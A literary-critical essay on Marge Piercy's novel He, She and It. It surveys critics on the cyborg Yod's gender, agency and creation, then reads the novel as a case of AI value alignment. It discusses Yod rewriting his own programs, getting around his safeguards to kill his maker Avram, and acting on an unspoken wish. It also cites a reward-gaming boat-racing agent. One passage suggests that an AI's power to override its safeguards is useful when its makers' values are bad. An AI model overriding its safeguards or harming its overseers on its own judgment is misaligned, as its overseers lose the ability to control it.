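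Wight answers the charge by arguing that the conventional ideal of manhood depends on keeping its distance from anything feminine. Yod has both masculine and feminine traits and isn't embarrassed by any of them. To Shira, some of his behaviour seems feminine, some seems mechanical, and some is like that of every other man she has been with. This is a good answer as far as Yod is concerned, but it doesn't explain why his masculine traits came from a man and his feminine ones from a woman. Wight herself contrasts Yod with Nili, the altered warrior from Safed. In Yod, Piercy values the traits marked as feminine and criticises those marked as masculine, while Nili's strength, capacity for violence and concern for motherhood are all equally part of who she is.

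Molly Templeton argues in her Reactor essay that Avram's and Malkah's traits come from a society that tells men and women different stories, and are not inherent in either sex. Each programmer passes on what they learned, and Yod, who receives both stories, can choose between them. This reading fits Piercy's broad use of the word "programming".

Booker (1994), in *Woman on the Edge of a Genre*, complicates this reading by describing Tikva as a place of complete equality between the sexes, where presumably nobody would learn such conventional roles. But Booker also puts Malkah in her seventies. If so, she was a child around the time Piercy was writing the novel, and grew up in a world much more like Piercy's than Tikva. Other characters also support Templeton's reading. Shira considers herself far more violent than Gadi, and Rabbi Loew backs Chava's decision not to remarry and employs her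 as his secretary. The stereotype fits Avram and Malkah fairly well, but Piercy does not apply it to everyone.

Booker complains instead that Yod is too good to be interesting. He calls Yod "intellectually androgynous" and traces Avram's contribution to him to the masculine ideology of the Enlightenment. The result is a tender and tireless lover with flawless skin and no smell, who gets most of his pleasure from pleasing Shira. Booker says that Yod, taken literally, matches the stereotype of the ideal sensitive man and is tamer than the cyborg Donna Haraway had in mind. He cites an interview in which Haraway said she would "rather go to bed with a cyborg than a sensitive man".

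Booker prefers to read Yod as a parody. Western literature has a long line of artificial women made to suit men, starting with Galatea, the statue in classical myth that comes to life for its sculptor. Yod reverses the fantasy, and Booker thinks Yod's spotless body mocks men's disgust at the bodies of real women. According to Wight, Deery sees a similar reversal in how people treat Yod. He has to notice every shift in their moods and work without pay, and they can ridicule him as a sex toy.

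Summerhawk, in *He, She or It*, is more pleased with the reversal, because women are now free to program their own ideal of a man. She writes that the two people responsible for programming Yod are women, meaning Malkah and Shira. This leaves out Avram, who was responsible for the part of the design that causes most of the trouble, and makes Malkah's part look more innocent than it was. If Yod is a parody of the made-to-order woman, then his gentleness, like his violence, is something a maker wanted for their own use. Booker thinks Piercy saw this, because Shira could rebuild Yod with her own improvements but decides that nobody has the right to.

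Critics also disagree about the women in the novel. Gurman (2011) argues in *'The holy and powerful light that shines through history'* that Piercy's powerful, technologically enhanced women matter mainly as mothers. Nguyen, who quotes her, answers that Riva and Nili challenge the patriarchal family. Riva steals corporate secrets and carries herself like a general, and Shira turns out to be related to Nili, her mother's lover, through a shared sperm donor. Either critic could cite Shira, who ends the book with her son at home and a senior job in the town's defence.

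### Whether Yod's last act was his own

In Summerhawk's account, Yod had little say in the final decision. The town meeting put off the question of his citizenship until a committee could study it. Meanwhile, the people in charge of security agreed that the best option was to send him to Y-S to destroy himself. Only Malkah and Shira objected, calling it murder. Riva told Yod that she would choose such a death herself, and he replied, "But you have a choice." Although the idea of facing the enemy excited him, he said he did not go willingly.

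Nguyen reads the ending as an ethical refusal of militarism. She borrows the idea of "non-repetition" from transitional justice, the field concerned with how societies deal with past atrocities. Under United Nations principles adopted in 2005, the reparation owed to victims of gross human rights violations includes guarantees that the abuses will not happen again. Yod gives such a guarantee by destroying the laboratory, and Nguyen expects Tikva to remember him for it. She connects his decision with Malkah's tale of Joseph, which gave him a Jewish history and a set of principles.

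This fits Yod's destruction of the laboratory better than his death, which he did not go to willingly. Nguyen also finds self-defence among the principles in Malkah's tale, so the tale did not simply teach Yod to reject fighting. The bomb he set to prevent anyone from making more weapons like him also killed Avram.

Botelho thinks Yod is bound to die but is free to destroy the technology. Wight takes a similar but bleaker view, that Yod can turn the violence in him against Avram, who put it there, but cannot escape it. She also thinks Yod's death suggests that Piercy had trouble imagining a lasting alternative to the kind of man Avram wanted.

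Templeton doubts that anyone can separate what Yod chose from what his makers put into him. She writes in Reactor that Yod controls his own story and also completes his programming. She has a point, because earlier influences shaped even his decision to destroy the laboratory. His guilt about killing grew out of the needs Malkah gave him, and he had learned from Joseph what a maker may do to a being who is no longer useful. But if tracing the decision to Yod's programming meant that it was not his own, people would have no acts of their own either, because they too are programmed in Piercy's sense of the word.

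Waskow thinks the story of Joseph affects Yod at a different level than computer code does, one that seems to involve free will. Whether or not he is right, we can ask what Yod could have refused and what he wanted. By that test, Avram forced Yod's death on him, but Yod chose to destroy the laboratory, so Botelho's reading holds up better than Nguyen's.

### Whether Avram and Malkah were wrong to make him

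Botelho blames the purpose Yod was built for, not the act of creating him. Botelho compares the novel with the television series *Battlestar Galactica* (2004–9), in which machines descended from military models destroy most of humanity and an admiral blames people for having "decided to play God". Botelho finds no such general condemnation of creating machines in Piercy's novel. Yod never turns on the town, and Piercy is willing to let technology protect people from disasters they caused.

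Wight reads Avram's death in almost the opposite way. Avram wanted godlike power and his own creation killed him, so in her view Piercy partly endorses a conservative strand of Judaism that treats making a golem as competing with God. Some thirteenth-century kabbalists forbade it for that reason, though others admired it as proof of the maker's holiness. Wight also points to Avram's name. In one tradition, the first man to make a golem was Abram. When he finished, he received an extra letter, a sign of God's name, and became Abraham, whereas Piercy's Avram never receives the letter.

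Malkah's survival counts against Wight's reading, since she also helped to make Yod. Summerhawk quotes a later conversation in which Malkah says that she and Avram committed a crime against Yod by "the very act of programming him for our purposes", but that she cannot regret knowing someone she loved. Her guilt is about what they wanted him for, which is close to Botelho's verdict. That guilt would be hard to explain if she thought he should never have existed.

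### Reading the novel as a case of value alignment

Botelho and the other critics write about gender, personhood and conscience. They don't discuss Yod in terms of value alignment, although the difference between making a mind and choosing its purpose also matters to artificial intelligence researchers. An early reviewer, Yee (1993), came fairly close. His review *Body of Glass* praised Piercy for working through the consequences of her ideas and, according to an extract on her website, said that she takes on ethical dilemmas likely to arise in developing artificial intelligence.

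Other writers have linked the golem of legend to the alignment problem. The Atlanta Jewish Times' *Is Artificial Intelligence the New 'Golem'?* gives the example of a golem who takes orders too literally, and Aish's *AI and the Golem* uses a golem who turns violent. Extending the idea to Yod is an interpretation, though a fairly natural one.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem in a 1960 paper, three decades before *He, She and It*, according to *The Virtuous Machine* (2018). *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) adds that science fiction has often presented artificial intelligence as a distinctive moral challenge. Any claim that Piercy's book is an early treatment must therefore rest on how closely she works through the problem.

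In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) doubts that engineers can solve the technical side of alignment first and load whatever values they like afterwards, because how they build a machine may affect which values it can hold. In reinforcement learning, for example, a system learns by maximising a numerical reward. Gabriel thinks this suits moral theories about producing the most good better than theories about rights that nobody may violate.

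Botelho finds a contradiction in Yod's design, because the learning he needs to pass as a man also gives him empathy. This is a version of the difficulty Gabriel describes. The causes are quite different, but in both cases a decision about how to build the machine restricts the choice of values.

The comparison is strongest where the makers disagree. Since people hold different moral beliefs, Gabriel argues, the main task is to find a fair way of choosing a machine's principles, so that some people do not simply impose their values on the rest. Tikva had a town meeting for such arguments, but Avram worked in secret, Malkah bypassed him, and Yod had already been fighting for the town by the time it debated him. Yod ended up with two sets of values, and his makers had never agreed which should take priority when they conflicted.

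*The Challenge of Value Alignment* notes that most technical discussion imagines one person and one machine, and calls for more thought about "social value alignment". In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment as a relationship among the artificial agent, its user, its developer and society. Piercy's novel includes roughly these four parties. Avram and Malkah are the developers, Tikva is the user, and the ban on human-shaped robots, which Avram ignores, reflects the wishes of the wider society.

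Gabriel discusses several ways to teach a machine values without writing them down as rules. It can learn from an expert's conduct or from data about large numbers of people, or its makers can try out many agents and keep the ones that behave best. Shira's lessons resemble the first method, and Avram's ten cyborgs are a crude and rather brutal version of the last. Gabriel objects that none of these methods avoids the moral question, because somebody still has to decide who the expert is, which data to use and what counts as behaving best. For Avram, the best cyborg was the one who could guard the town and pass as a man. Yod found some of his own data when he downloaded *Frankenstein*, which upset him.

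Malkah's tale of Joseph fits the methods Gabriel describes less well. Those methods mostly involve inferring people's aims from their behaviour, but Malkah wants Yod to think about what Joseph and Loew did, not to copy them. Joseph killed people, and Loew unmade him. Her approach is closer to moral education than to learning by example, and it leaves Yod free to reach a conclusion she had not planned.

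On the technical side, Gabriel wants artificial agents to do reliably what they ought to do. Malkah made that much harder when she let Yod rewrite his own programs. An engineer would have to call Avram's death a serious failure, since Yod killed a man he was supposed to be unable to injure. Yet if Avram was wrong to want more conscious weapons, Yod could not have stopped him without a way around his safeguards. The power to revise values is dangerous when the original values are good but useful when they are bad, and Avram and Malkah disagreed about which of Yod's values were good.

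### A weapon that worked

Many standard examples of misalignment involve a machine that misses what people meant. Gabriel describes an artificial agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by maximising its score, and it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. He also cites King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and got exactly that. Yod's attack on the rosebush is a mistake of this sort.

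The killing of Josh is harder to classify. Wight writes that Shira admits Yod was acting on her unspoken wish. Gabriel distinguishes a machine that follows a person's instructions from one that serves their intentions, preferences or interests, or one that does what is morally right. If Wight is correct, Yod may have done something that part of Shira wanted but that she never asked for and could not have defended. A machine that guesses at people's wishes can make mistakes that one that only follows instructions would not.

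For most of the novel, though, Yod does what Avram built him to do. Gabriel quotes Wiener's warning that people should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Avram did desire the purpose he put into Yod. He wanted a weapon that would defend Tikva no matter what happened to it.

Gabriel allows for this kind of failure when he says that a system could be safe and reliable but still far from what is best. His main concern is what artificial intelligence might do to people and other sentient creatures. In Piercy's novel, the machine is one of the creatures that suffer, and making Yod more obedient would only have made his suffering worse. Better engineering might have saved the rosebush, and perhaps Josh, but it would still have been wrong to build someone with a conscience and then order him to kill.
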